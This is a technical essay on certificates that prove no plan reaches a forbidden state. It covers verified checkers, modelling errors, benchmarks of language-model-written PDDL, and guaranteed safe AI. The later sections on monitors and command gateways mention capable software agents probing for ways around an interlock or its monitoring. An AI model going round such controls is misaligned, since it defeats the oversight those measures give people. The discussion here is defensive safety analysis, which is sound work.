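Whether a language model wrote a proof matters less in Isabelle than it would on paper, because Isabelle, like Lean, passes every proof through a small kernel that accepts only valid inferences. A language model may write a clumsy or needlessly long proof, but the kernel rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. The argument for certificates applies here too, with the language model as the planner and the kernel as the checker.

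However, the kernel cannot check whether a definition captures what its author intended. Suppose a formalisation had the goal test backwards and required s ⊆ G instead of G ⊆ s. The valve task with the goal {openB} would then have no reachable goal state, because every reachable state contains a "closed" variable. The kernel would accept a correct proof that the task is unsolvable under this definition, although open-B achieves the goal in one step. Readers therefore need to study the definitions and the statements of the main theorems, but can skip the proofs.

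Formal proof can expose some errors in definitions. For example, mistakenly omitting the initial state from the definition of dead states made the soundness theorem false, so no proof assistant could have accepted a proof of it. The dangerous errors leave every theorem true but change what it means.

A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, a kernel will accept a proof of any statement from the assumptions "x is open" and "x is not open". Traytel guards against this by giving concrete examples that satisfy each set of assumptions. One example combines a pattern-database certificate with an A* certificate, as Dold and colleagues intended.

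The verified pieces do not yet form a single proof. Traytel's theorem is in Isabelle, CakePB's proof is in HOL4, and PBLean and Nicodemus's validator are in Lean. A theorem proved in one system is not automatically a theorem in another. A practical tool would also need a program that writes the constraints for VeriPB, and a proof that its output matches the encoding in Traytel's theorem.

### A longer verified chain for temporal planning

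In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) verified both an encoding and its connection to a checker. They work on temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap, and which includes classical planning as a special case.

In one example, a person has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar with a single match. The match burns for five seconds, each fuse takes two seconds to mend, and the person has only one hand free. Three repairs need six seconds of light, so the task has no plan.

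Modifying temporal planners to write compact certificates would take substantial changes, so Wang and Abdulaziz use a model checker instead. Their system has four steps:

1. A grounder turns the problem into concrete actions. It is unverified.
2. An encoder translates the actions into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. It has a correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL.
3. A model checker, TChecker, searches for a run that reaches the goal. If it finds none, it writes a certificate. It is unverified.
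4. A certificate checker by Wimmer and von Mutius confirms the certificate. It also has a correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL.

The model checker takes the planner's role, so it does not have to be trusted. The encoder would still have had to be trusted, because a certificate for the wrong automata proves nothing about the cellar.

The encoding is too intricate to check by eye. Each action has its own automaton, with two clocks that record the time since the action last started and last ended. Another automaton sets up the initial state and tests for the goal. Each fact that running actions depend on, such as the match being lit, has a counter for how many of them need it, and no action can make the fact false until the counter returns to zero. In the cellar task, the rule that the hand can do only one thing at a time takes 27 clock constraints. Wang and Abdulaziz report that their proof closes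 gaps in earlier informal proofs of such encodings.

The encoding deliberately tests conditions on numbers that must hold throughout an action, such as a minimum fuel level, only when the action starts and ends. The automata can therefore simulate every valid plan but also some invalid ones. If they cannot reach the goal, the original problem has no plan. However, the system cannot certify some unsolvable problems, because the automata may reach the goal through an invalid plan.

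The guarantee also depends on the definition of a plan. Wang and Abdulaziz exclude plans in which an action overlaps with another copy of itself, because without this condition, whether a plan exists can be undecidable. A certificate therefore does not rule out such plans. Wang and Abdulaziz do allow unrelated actions to start at the same instant, which one of the encodings they build on did not, so their certificates rule out more plans than a certificate based on that encoding would.

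Wang and Abdulaziz conclude from their experiments that the system is practical. It cannot certify the answers of existing temporal planners, because these do not produce the certificates that its checker reads. The unverified grounder must still be trusted, and here it must also convert some fractional durations into whole numbers. If mending a fuse took 1.5 seconds, the three repairs would fit into the match's five seconds. A grounder that rounded 1.5 up to 2, instead of doubling every duration, would turn this solvable problem into the unsolvable one above, and the verified encoder and checker would certify the result as unsolvable.

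## Certifying that no plan reaches a forbidden state

The goal of the valve task, {openA, openB}, is the situation its designers want to prevent. Other safety questions can be modeled the same way, with the actions that can occur as the task's actions, the system's present situation as the initial state and the forbidden condition as the goal. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, credit this use of planners to Albarghouthi, Baier and McIlraith, who proposed it in 2009 as a way to verify systems in general.

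An accepted unsolvability certificate proves that no sequence of modelled actions leads from the given initial state to a state where the forbidden condition holds. It also rules out sequences that pass through such a state, because the part up to that point would itself be a plan. The result holds whether the actions are chosen by a planner with another goal, an operator or a saboteur, as long as the model contains every action they can take.

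A single known plan needs no such proof, because a program can simulate it and test the forbidden condition in every state along the way. This check is not enough if the planner may change its plan halfway or a person may intervene. In the valve task with force-open-B, the action that overrides the interlock, the plan open-A, close-A, open-B never has both valves open at once. But if an operator forces valve B open after the first step, both are open.

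### Every sequence, or every plan for one goal

Shrinah and Eder propose a check that lies between these two. In one of their examples, starting a microwave oven with its door open leads to an error state, so a check of all sequences reports a fault, although a planner that has to heat food would close the door first and avoid the error. They argue that such false alarms lead designers to restrict their models needlessly. They therefore count a sequence as a counterexample only if it is a plan for the given goal, violates the safety property and contains no shorter plan for the same goal.

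An unsolvability certificate can also show that plans avoid forbidden states. The modeller adds a variable that becomes true in any forbidden state and stays true, makes it part of the goal, and blocks all actions once the original goal holds. If the new task is unsolvable, no plan that stops at the first goal state reaches a forbidden state.

Shrinah and Eder tested the idea on a task in which a diver photographs an underwater cave. When they set no goal, their tools found a plan in which the diver swam in with one oxygen tank and could not return. When they set the goal of taking the photograph and surfacing, one tool still found a plan in which the diver reached the goal, went back into the water and drowned. Once they also blocked actions after the goal, the tools found no unsafe plan.

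This result holds only if one planner chooses every action, pursues this goal and then stops. In a kitchen, a person can start a microwave with the door open, so the alarm that Shrinah and Eder call false may warn of a real hazard. The check must also be repeated for every goal, although they expect most applications to have few goals.

Their construction is stricter than their definition. For the goal {openB} in the task with force-open-B, the sequence open-A, force-open-B is not a counterexample by definition, because force-open-B alone reaches the goal. Blocking actions after the goal does not rule out this sequence, so the tools would still report it. The check is therefore conservative, and if it finds no counterexamples, the result also covers planners that take detours before the goal.

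### Conditions with "or" and "not"

A STRIPS goal lists variables that must all be true, so a modeller with several forbidden conditions can either create one task for each or make a new variable, bad, the goal. The second option needs one extra action per forbidden condition. Each action requires its condition and adds bad. A single inductive set often rules out all the conditions. The valve formula, for example, also rules out either valve being both open and closed.

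Expressing "not" requires a complementary variable, such as closedA for openA. Every action that changes one of the two must also change the other. Suppose both valves may be open only while an alarm sounds, so the forbidden condition includes alarmOff. If the action that silences the alarm fails to add alarmOff, the forbidden condition may not hold in the model when both valves are open and the alarm is silent. The task may then be unsolvable even though the real system can reach the forbidden state.

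Expanding nested conditions can produce a huge number of alternatives. For example, "each of 20 valves is open or leaking" expands into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Using one helper variable per valve avoids this. A special action first stops all ordinary actions, so that the helper variables all describe the same state. Each valve then has two evaluation actions, 40 in total. One sets the valve's helper variable if the valve is open, and the other sets it if the valve is leaking. The goal requires all 20 helper variables to be true.

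### Forbidden orderings

Some accidents depend on the order of events. Suppose valve B must not open until valve A has been open once, because the flow through A flushes the pipe. No single state of the valve task records whether A has been open, so the modeller adds a memory variable, notYetA, which is true at the start and which open-A deletes. The forbidden condition is then {openB, notYetA}.

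In the original task, open-B reaches this condition in one step. Suppose the designers add a latch that open-A sets and open-B requires. The following formula is a certificate for the new task:

(¬openB ∨ ¬notYetA) ∧ (¬latchA ∨ ¬notYetA)

Open-A deletes notYetA, which makes both clauses true. Open-B requires latchA, so the second clause implies that notYetA is already false. The closing actions cannot make either clause false. The second clause links the machine's latch to the variable that exists only for the proof.

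PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, has constraints for such requirements. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, translate five kinds into ordinary planning tasks:

| Constraint | Requirement | What the translation records |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | nothing |
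| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | whether φ has been true |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier one | whether ψ has been true |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | whether the constraint is satisfied so far |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | whether the constraint is satisfied so far |

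Once a sequence violates an always, at-most-once or sometime-before constraint, no continuation can repair it, so the violation can be treated as a forbidden state. Sometime and sometime-after constraints require an event that may still happen, so they can fail only at the end of a plan. A certificate can show that no plan reaches its goal without that event, but not that the event will ever happen.

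The translation uses regression, which computes what must be true before an action for a condition to hold after it. Regressing the condition that both valves are open through force-open-B gives openA, since the action itself opens B. To keep the valves from ever being open together, the translation therefore allows force-open-B only when valve A is not open, which is the interlock that the action was meant to override.

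The translated task has a plan exactly if the original task has one that obeys the constraints. If the translated task is unsolvable, no plan that obeys the constraints reaches the goal, but the constraints could still be broken. To show that they can't be, the modeller must instead use the regressed condition to determine when the action adds a variable called violated, and make that variable the goal.

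The translation has two drawbacks for certification. It produces conditional effects, which the certifying planners described earlier did not support, and it needs the task grounded into concrete actions. Bonassi and colleagues' system solved 311 of 416 test tasks, and the next best solved 235. But in one domain, where many tasks were too large to ground, it solved only 22 of 98, while another system solved 58. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) translates the constraints without grounding, which makes the translated task orders of magnitude smaller. A certificate checker that works on concrete actions still needs the grounded task.

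### Other starting points

A checker tests only whether the initial state lies in the inductive set, but the certificate holds from every state in the set because, as Eriksson shows, an inductive set contains every state reachable from any of its members. The valve formula describes eight states, so the certificate holds from all eight. Three of them are physically possible, so the guarantee still holds after a power cut that leaves valve A open. To cover a whole set of possible starting states, the checker can test whether the inductive set contains that set, which is an entailment test like the others.

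Proofs about dead states do not transfer as easily, since a state can be dead merely because it is unreachable from the initial state. The proof that joined two separate arguments for the valve task shows that all states satisfying the interlock clause are dead. One of them is {openA, closedA, closedB}, from which open-B leads directly to the forbidden condition. The proof is correct if the system starts with both valves properly closed, but it would be wrong if the system started in that state. Only rules D7 and D9 refer to the initial state, so a proof that uses neither holds for every state in the sets it proves dead.

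### Chance and other agents

*FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals* (2020) describes a common way to model chance in classical planning. Each action with several possible outcomes becomes several actions with the same precondition, one per outcome. If the resulting task is unsolvable, no combination of outcomes leads to the forbidden condition.

Letting the planner choose the outcomes of nondeterministic actions is optimistic when searching for a plan, because the plan may rely on outcomes that nobody controls. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), a study of planning for business processes, makes this assumption and concedes that it is a very strong simplification. For a safety proof, the same assumption is cautious, because the proof must rule out every combination of outcomes that could lead to a forbidden state.

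Other agents can be modelled the same way, by making their possible moves actions too. The proof then covers any agent moving at any time, any number of times, but it doesn't automatically cover two agents moving at once. In the initial state of the valve task, for example, open-A and open-B are both applicable. If two operators press their buttons at the same instant and the interlock reads both valves as closed, both valves open, although no sequence of the four actions leads to that state. The modeller must either add the simultaneous move as a separate action or be sure that the controller handles requests one at a time.

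A certificate that covers every outcome does not always exist. Suppose closedA and closedB are sensor readings, and valve A can jam so that its sensor reports it closed while it is still open. The action close-A then has a second outcome, which adds closedA without deleting openA. The state in which both openA and closedA hold was previously a by-product of the encoding, but it is now physically possible. The sequence open-A, jammed close-A, open-B reaches the forbidden condition, so the certificate no longer exists.

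A controller that could see that valve A is open could still prevent the accident by trying again to close A and keeping B shut until A closes. An algorithm in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) determines when such a strategy exists. It removes every action that has an outcome in a dead-end state, marks each state from which the remaining actions cannot reach the goal as a dead end, and repeats until nothing changes. To use it for safety, one can mark the forbidden states as dead ends at the start.

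An unsolvability certificate can then cover the chosen strategy. The modeller restricts the controller's actions to the states where the strategy uses them and leaves every outcome and every other agent unrestricted. In the example, open-B then also requires that valve A is really shut, which makes the task unsolvable again. The proof now depends on the controller following the strategy.

Some domains have no safe strategy. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) discusses a domain with a robot and a baby in which every relevant action may lead to an unrecoverable state. If a valve can burst at any moment, neither a certificate nor a strategy can rule out the burst, so one can only estimate how likely it is.

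### Hidden state and numbers

The repaired controller's actions depend on whether valve A is shut, but its sensor gives the same reading whether the valve is open or shut. Classical planning does not model what an agent can observe. This does not weaken a proof that covers all action sequences, because such a proof also rules out sequences that succeed by a lucky guess. It can undermine a proof about a strategy, since the model may let the controller react to facts its sensors cannot detect. The modeller has to represent the actual state and the sensor reading as separate variables and let the controller's actions depend only on readings. In the example, this makes the accident reachable again until the designers add another source of information, such as a flow meter.

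Numeric variables cause a more fundamental problem. Wang and Abdulaziz note that planning is undecidable when these variables are unbounded. Therefore, no sound certificate format can be complete for such tasks. If one were, a program could decide every task by searching through all plans and all certificates side by side, since one of the two searches would always succeed.

Some numeric tasks still have simple certificates. If a pump adds 10 litres to a tank only when the level is at most 90, and draining never raises the level, then "at most 100 litres" is an inductive condition. Wang and Abdulaziz avoid the problem for many tasks by first inferring finite bounds for the numbers. For hybrid systems, which mix discrete switches with continuous change, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites an approach that checks only a bounded part of the behaviour, and only approximately.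 A negative answer from such a method is weaker than an unsolvability certificate because it does not rule out longer runs.

### What optimality adds

An optimality certificate concerns the cost of reaching an ordinary goal, so its link to safety is indirect. If every action has a positive cost, an optimal plan contains no unnecessary steps, because removing them would lower its cost. This rules out plans with needless detours, including detours through forbidden states. Shrinah and Eder's definition also excludes such plans. If some actions have zero cost, an optimal plan may still contain detours.

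An optimality certificate does not rule out a harmful plan when that plan has the lowest cost. Suppose valve A starts open and the goal is {openB}. Closing A and then opening B costs 2, while force-open-B costs 9 and leaves both valves open, which is the forbidden state. A planner that returns only optimal plans will choose the safe plan, but only because of the cost assigned to force-open-B. If that cost were 1, force-open-B would be the optimal plan, and the certificate would correctly confirm this.

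A lower bound on the forbidden condition itself is more useful. In the valve task with force-open-B, Dold and colleagues' certificate gave a bound of 10, so no plan costing less than 10 can pass through the forbidden condition, whatever its goal.

This bound applies to the total cost since the initial state. Suppose an executive accepts any plan that costs at most 9. It first runs open-A for the goal {openA}, at a cost of 1, and then force-open-B for the goal {openB}, at a cost of 9. Each plan is within the limit, but together they cause the accident. A limit for each plan must be below the smallest bound over all states in which a plan may start. For the three safe states of the two valves, the bounds are 9, 10 and 11, so a limit of 8 per plan is safe.

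Action costs can also count failures. If each jam or false reading costs 1 and all normal actions cost 0, a lower bound of 2 on the cost of reaching a forbidden state proves that no single failure is enough to reach one. The jam in valve A violates this requirement because it is enough by itself. An interlock that compares two sensors on valve A could satisfy the requirement, provided that no single event, such as a power surge, can make both sensors read falsely. If such an event is possible, the model needs an action for it that also costs 1.

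### Safety invariants in model checking

Model checkers prove the same kind of statement, and their inductive invariants meet the same three conditions as an inductive certificate. The main difference is what the system description covers. A grounded planning task has a fixed set of objects, so a certificate for two valves does not apply to a plant with three. The model checker by Conchon, Mebsout and Zaïdi works on parameterised systems, where one proof can cover any number of components.

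Model checking also deals with liveness properties, which require that something desirable eventually happens. An unsolvability certificate cannot establish these properties or show that a system is safe only because it does nothing. If a modelling error made both opening actions inapplicable, the valve task would be unsolvable and its certificate even simpler. A sensible test is therefore to find and validate plans for the system's normal goals, such as {openA} and {openB}, in the same model. Shrinah and Eder also first check that the goal is achievable.

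### Attackers in a network

In network security, the forbidden state is the attacker's goal. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) models a defender who can patch software or change firewalls, followed by an attacker who plans against the resulting network. The attacker has a starting position, a goal, a set of possible exploits and a budget. If the planning task is unsolvable after the defender's changes, the modelled attacker cannot reach the goal.

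In their example, a web server is open to the internet, and a database is in a protected part of the network. An exploit against the web server succeeds with probability 0.5, has no effect with probability 0.49 and crashes the server with probability 0.01. Their method looks for the attack with the highest chance of success. Treating each outcome as a separate action reduces this to the simpler problem of determining whether that chance is above zero.

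Many attacker models assume that attackers gain access and never lose it, so actions have no delete effects. The delete relaxation then leaves the task unchanged, so the inductive set that h^max uses for dead ends, a list of unreachable facts, certifies every unsolvable task of this kind. Suppose the web server is the only vulnerable machine reachable from the internet, and the defender patches it. The list then contains control of the web server, the workstation and the database. A program checks the list by confirming that each exploit that would yield an item on it either requires another item on it or relies on the patched vulnerability.

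Speicher and colleagues note that real attackers, and often the modellers, lack complete knowledge of the network. Partially observable Markov decision processes represent this ignorance explicitly but scale poorly, so Speicher and colleagues approximate it with probabilistic outcomes. An unsolvability certificate holds even for an attacker who knows everything, so the attacker's ignorance cannot invalidate it. The defender's ignorance can, because an unrecorded vulnerability is an action missing from the model. One partial remedy is to include unknown exploits as high-cost actions. The task will then usually be solvable, but a lower bound can show that every attack costs more than the attacker's budget.

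In *On the Soundness of Infrastructure Adversaries* (2021), Dax and Künnemann examine when a planning model of an attacker is complete enough for such claims. They call a model sound if every attack possible in a more detailed model of the network protocols has a counterpart among the planning model's action sequences. They show that soundness follows from safety properties, which existing protocol verifiers can prove. When they applied the method to a published model of attacks on email, they found two flaws, and the corrected model passed. The converse, that every attack in the planning model is possible in the detailed model, depends on a liveness property that the usual tools cannot verify. If the converse fails, the unsolvability claim still holds, but a defender may spend money preventing attacks that could not happen.

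## When the domain model is wrong

Dax and Künnemann's condition for attacker models, that every step possible in the real system needs a counterpart in the model, applies to any domain model. In the valve task, the three-clause certificate covers only the four modelled actions. Suppose the plant also has the override force-open-B, which the modeller left out because nobody mentioned it. An operator can then reach the forbidden state in two steps. The checker was still right to accept the certificate, because the task it received has no plan.

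The hard part is learning that the override exists. Once someone reports it, the certificate makes the gap easy to find. The twelve old checks still hold, and the new action needs three more, one for each clause. The A clause holds because force-open-B does not change valve A, and the B clause holds because the action deletes closedB. The check of the interlock clause fails because applying the action in {openA, closedB} leads to a state outside the certified set.

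### Errors that hide a plan and errors that invent one

A modeling error can make a true certificate misleading only if the real system can leave the certified set. For example, omitting an action that only rings a bell is harmless. The dangerous errors are those that hide a plan, as with bugs in a parser or grounder, but in the cases below the PDDL file itself is wrong.

Some errors can never hide a plan. Treat the plant as a STRIPS task over the same variables as the model, and suppose the model differs from it only in the following ways:

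- It has extra actions.
- Its actions lack some preconditions, have extra add effects or lack some delete effects.
- Extra variables are true at the start.
- The forbidden condition lacks some variables.

When the same actions run in the plant and in the model, every variable that is true in the plant is also true in the model. This holds at the start, and each action preserves it. An action that applies in the plant also applies in the model, because the model's version requires nothing extra. The model's version also adds every variable that the plant's version adds, and deletes only variables that the plant's version deletes. So if the plant reaches the forbidden condition, the model does too. If such a permissive model has no plan, the plant has none either.

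Errors in the opposite direction carry no such protection. The table lists both kinds for the valves.

| Error in the model | Valve example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | The model lacks force-open-B | Hidden plan |
| Missing add effect | Opening A raises the pressure and pushes B open, but open-A does not add openB | Hidden plan |
| Missing delete effect | open-A does not delete closedA | False alarm |
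| Extra delete effect | close-A always deletes openA, but the real valve can jam open | Hidden plan |
| Precondition too strict | open-B requires closedA, but nobody connected the real interlock to valve A | Hidden plan |
| Precondition too loose | open-B does not require closedA | False alarm |
| Wrong initial state | Valve A is open at the start while its sensor reports it closed | Hidden plan, if the real starting state is outside the certified set |
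| Forbidden condition too narrow | The real danger is that two fluids mix, and residue from A stays in the pipe | Hidden plan: open-A, close-A, open-B |
| Forbidden condition too broad | The condition is openB alone | False alarm |

The argument assumes that preconditions only require variables to be true. If the interlock required openB to be false, an extra true variable could make the model block an action that the plant allows. Lower bounds on cost behave like unsolvability, but they can also be wrong because the model overstates an action's cost. If the model gives force-open-B a cost of 9 and the real cost is 1, the proved bound is too high.

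A permissive model is therefore the cautious choice for a safety proof, but it can make the proof impossible. If the modeller lets operators turn any valve by hand at any time, the forbidden state becomes reachable and no certificate exists. Designers who want a certificate then have a motive to restrict the model until the proof succeeds, and any restriction that doesn't hold in the real plant is the dangerous kind of error.

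### Why nobody notices

When a planner returns a plan, someone reads it or tries it and may notice that the model is wrong. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a system in which a language model drafts the PDDL and users correct it. Users were not expected to catch every factual error by reading the model, since they may not be aware of a constraint until they see a plan that breaks it. A failed plan usually points to a missing precondition or effect in one of its actions.

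When a planner reports that a task is unsolvable, there is no plan to inspect for errors in the model. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) calls unsolvability perhaps the hardest of the problems that involve revising a planning model, especially with people in the loop. Users in that setting expected a plan, so not getting one gave them a reason to look for a fault, whereas a safety engineer who hopes the task is unsolvable has no such reason.

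There seem to be no published counts of the faults in hand-written PDDL models. Researchers more often deliberately introduce faults into good models and measure how well a program repairs them. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used 12 competition domains with randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with positive test plans, which had to run and reach the goal, and negative test plans, which had to fail at a specified action.

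The baseline was an older symbolic program that looks for the smallest set of changes that satisfies every test. Its changes always pass the tests, but on average it found only 41% of the correct changes, and 69% of the changes it made were correct. A model can therefore be consistent with every test plan and still contain most of the errors introduced into it.

In the valve example, suppose open-B has lost its precondition closedA, and a test requires that the sequence open-A, open-B fail at the second action. The model passes if we restore the precondition, but also if we add a false delete effect that makes open-A remove closedB. Under the false repair the task is still unsolvable, but its certificate relies on an effect that the plant does not have. A positive test, such as opening A, closing it and then opening B, would expose the mistake.

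Language models did better at finding the original faults, because they can use a name like "unlock-door" to guess what an action should require. Given only the damaged domain and no tests, the best model, GLM 5.2, found 83% of the correct changes, and 93% of the changes it made were correct. Yet the repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests on average, and only 6% in the Thoughtful domain. When the prompt included the tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best average, 92%.

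These figures come from one run per domain, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out a domain with deliberately misleading names. The permitted repairs only add or remove preconditions and effects of existing actions, so none of the programs could have restored force-open-B.

### Models that language models write

Engineers increasingly ask language models to write PDDL from plain-language descriptions. Three checks on the result are easy to confuse: whether the file parses, whether the task it describes has a plan, and whether that task is the one the user asked for.

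Suppose both valves start closed and a user asks to "end with valve B open and valve A closed". A goal that uses an undeclared variable does not parse. The goal {closedA} parses, and the empty plan satisfies it, but it is not what the user asked for. The goal {openB, closedA} is correct. The shorter goal {openB} is also correct, because valve A is closed in every reachable state where B is open, but comparing only the text of the goals would wrongly reject it.

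*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) is a benchmark that recognises such equivalences. It contains 145,918 pairs of a text description and a correct PDDL problem file, from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The language model receives the description and the domain file, which lists the actions, and writes the initial state and the goal. A checking program turns the model's file and the correct one into graphs of objects and facts, adds to each goal every fact that holds in all reachable goal states, and tests whether the objects of the two files can be matched so that the graphs coincide.

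Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% had a plan, and 24.8% were correct. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, got the highest share correct, 34.2%, after extra training on the benchmark. So in 2024, the fact that a planner found a plan was almost no evidence that the file matched the user's request.

By 2026 stronger models had nearly closed this gap in the same three domains. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave each model up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model received feedback from a parser, a check against the domain file, a planner, the plan validator VAL and a language model critic. The pipeline accepted a file only if it passed all five. Most runs covered 60 tasks, and some included a worked example in the prompt. The table gives the range between runs without and with one.

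| Model | Planetarium tasks: correct meaning | Tasks with time or numbers: accepted | Tasks with time or numbers: match the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The last column uses a stricter test than the first. It requires the same objects, initial facts, goal and quantity to optimise, though object names may differ. Rosa and colleagues stress that a file can fail this test and still be a usable description of the task, so the column does not give an error rate. Some mismatches are real errors, such as missing starting values for numbers or a missing optimisation target. The number of real errors is unknown because no program tests for equal meaning in these domains.

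Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven files that did not match their descriptions and rejected eight of the seventeen that did. In an earlier experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a language model looked for semantic errors in whole PDDL domains and was right 55% of the time, close to guessing. These tests are small, and one is more than a year old, but neither supports using a language model as the only reviewer.

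Informal language makes the task harder. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written in their own words. Every model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. Some failures came from ambiguous wording and others from things that the domain could not express. At 96%, an engineer who had 50 forbidden conditions translated should expect about two to be wrong, and the certificates would not show which ones.

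In all three translation studies, the language model wrote only the goal or the problem file. The studies are therefore relevant to the initial state and the forbidden condition, but the override is missing from the domain file, which Planetarium and Rosa and colleagues assume to be correct. Evidence about domain files is weaker because a good domain can take many forms. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 23 domains in which a model writes both files, but it tests only whether the resulting plans work and does not claim that the files match the originals in meaning. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) checks the files with VAL and a planner, then gives them to human experts for the part of the judgement that would be difficult to automate.

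Pipelines of this kind are also built for tasks that should have plans. Planetarium sends only solvable files to its equivalence check, so a correct description of the valve question, which has no plan, would count as a failure. In their repair prompt, Rosa and colleagues ask for a reachable goal. With the valve question, this would lead a language model to change a correct file until both valves could open. Accepting a file when the planner reports "unsolvable" instead would be worse, because the loop would then accept any mistake that makes a solvable task look unsolvable.

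### Reviewing the model

Expert review can be more focused than reading the whole PDDL file, because a certificate shows which parts of the model the proof uses. The twelve checks for the valves rely on six facts:

- open-A requires closedB and deletes closedA.
- open-B requires closedA and deletes closedB.
- close-A deletes openA.
- close-B deletes openB.

An engineer can take this list to the plant and test each item. The proof also relies on the model being right to omit any effect of open-A on valve B and any fifth action. Nothing in the file prompts a reviewer to ask about these omissions.

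Comparing the model with real behaviour helps with some of the absences. *SPAR* (2025), a study of generated domains for drones, compares a generated domain with a trusted one by running each domain's plans in the other. Plans that work only in the generated domain show that it allows too much. Plans that work only in the trusted domain matter more for a safety proof, because they show that the generated domain forbids something possible.

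An existing plant can serve as the trusted domain. Its operators can replay the control log in the model and look for changes that no modelled action explains. This method finds only changes that have already happened, so if nobody has used the override since logging began, the log will match the faulty model.

### Watching the certified set

The formula in a certificate can also be used for monitoring. After every change, a monitor reads the sensors and tests whether the observed state still satisfies the formula, which for the valves means evaluating three short clauses. If a clause is false, the proof ruled out the observed state, so the model must be wrong or a sensor has failed.

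In the override case, the alarm comes too late to prevent the accident. After open-A, the state {openA, closedB} satisfies all three clauses. The interlock clause fails only after force-open-B, when both valves are already open. The certified set contains states that are one unmodelled step away from the accident, and the monitor cannot distinguish them from safe ones. Any smaller certified set that still allows valve A to be open has the same problem.

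A monitor that also compares commands with state changes can sometimes detect the override before it does any harm. Suppose the operator first uses the override while valve A is closed. Valve B opens without an open-B command, which reveals the override even though the resulting state is ordinary and the formula still holds. If the operator first uses it while A is open, the warning again comes too late.

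Monitoring works best when the certified set is some distance from the forbidden state. For example, a certificate might prove that the level in a tank never exceeds 100 litres, while the tank overflows at 120. If an unrecorded inlet adds 2 litres a minute, the alarm sounds at 100 litres, ten minutes before the tank overflows. The valves have no such margin, because a single movement is enough to reach the forbidden state.

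*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with monitors that check whether the assumptions in its model of its surroundings still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over, with fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions. This needs a backup action that is safe without the full model, such as slowing down and stopping. For the valves, the natural backup is to close both, but they have to close before the fluids meet.

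### Enforcing the list of actions

Designers can make the list of actions complete instead of trying to find out whether it already is. They remove the override and place a gateway in front of the valves that accepts only the four modelled commands, and only when their preconditions hold. An inspector can then confirm from the design that force-open-B is absent, and the preconditions in the model are accurate because the gateway enforces them.

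This deals with missing actions and with preconditions that are too strict. It does not help with a missing effect, a jammed valve, a false sensor reading or a badly chosen forbidden condition. The gateway also becomes part of the trusted base, and it constrains only those who have to go through it, so an operator with a wrench can bypass it.

Similarly, a domain model with four actions does not describe what a software agent can do if it can run arbitrary programs, however carefully someone checked the proof. The model can be accurate if the agent's only access to the valves is a service that offers four commands. This difference is important when attackers or capable agents are involved. A random fault may never combine open-A with an unrecorded override, but someone looking for a way around the interlock will try that combination.

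### Can guarantees reach the real world?

AI safety researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the valve example, these correspond to the domain model, the forbidden condition, and the checker with its certificate.

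Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component. A formal proof relative to the model is at level 9 of 10 for verifiers, or level 10 if people can read and check it, as they can with the valve formula. A hand-written rule about one limited property is at level 3 of 7 for specifications. Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter for safety and, where feasible, to over-approximate them, which is the permissive direction in the table of errors.

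Sceptics accept that the proofs can be correct but question whether they carry over from the model to the world. A proof that a spacecraft's landing software has no design errors does not cover a broken transistor or a gust of wind. Many of the dangers that people most fear from AI involve human bodies, minds or societies, and no one has accurate enough models of these. Even a model with perfect laws would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can take. Finally, someone who receives a proof about a machine must still check that their machine is the one the proof describes, and must keep inspecting it for as long as it is in use.

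Biology is the usual test case. Dalrymple and colleagues list a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens as an achievable near-term goal. A proof is plausible if "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, because the specification is then about strings of symbols. If it means any harmful sequence, the specification depends on how human bodies react. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker said that a proposal that would need a detailed understanding of human DNA and RNA asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker does favour using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a replacement for other AI safety work.

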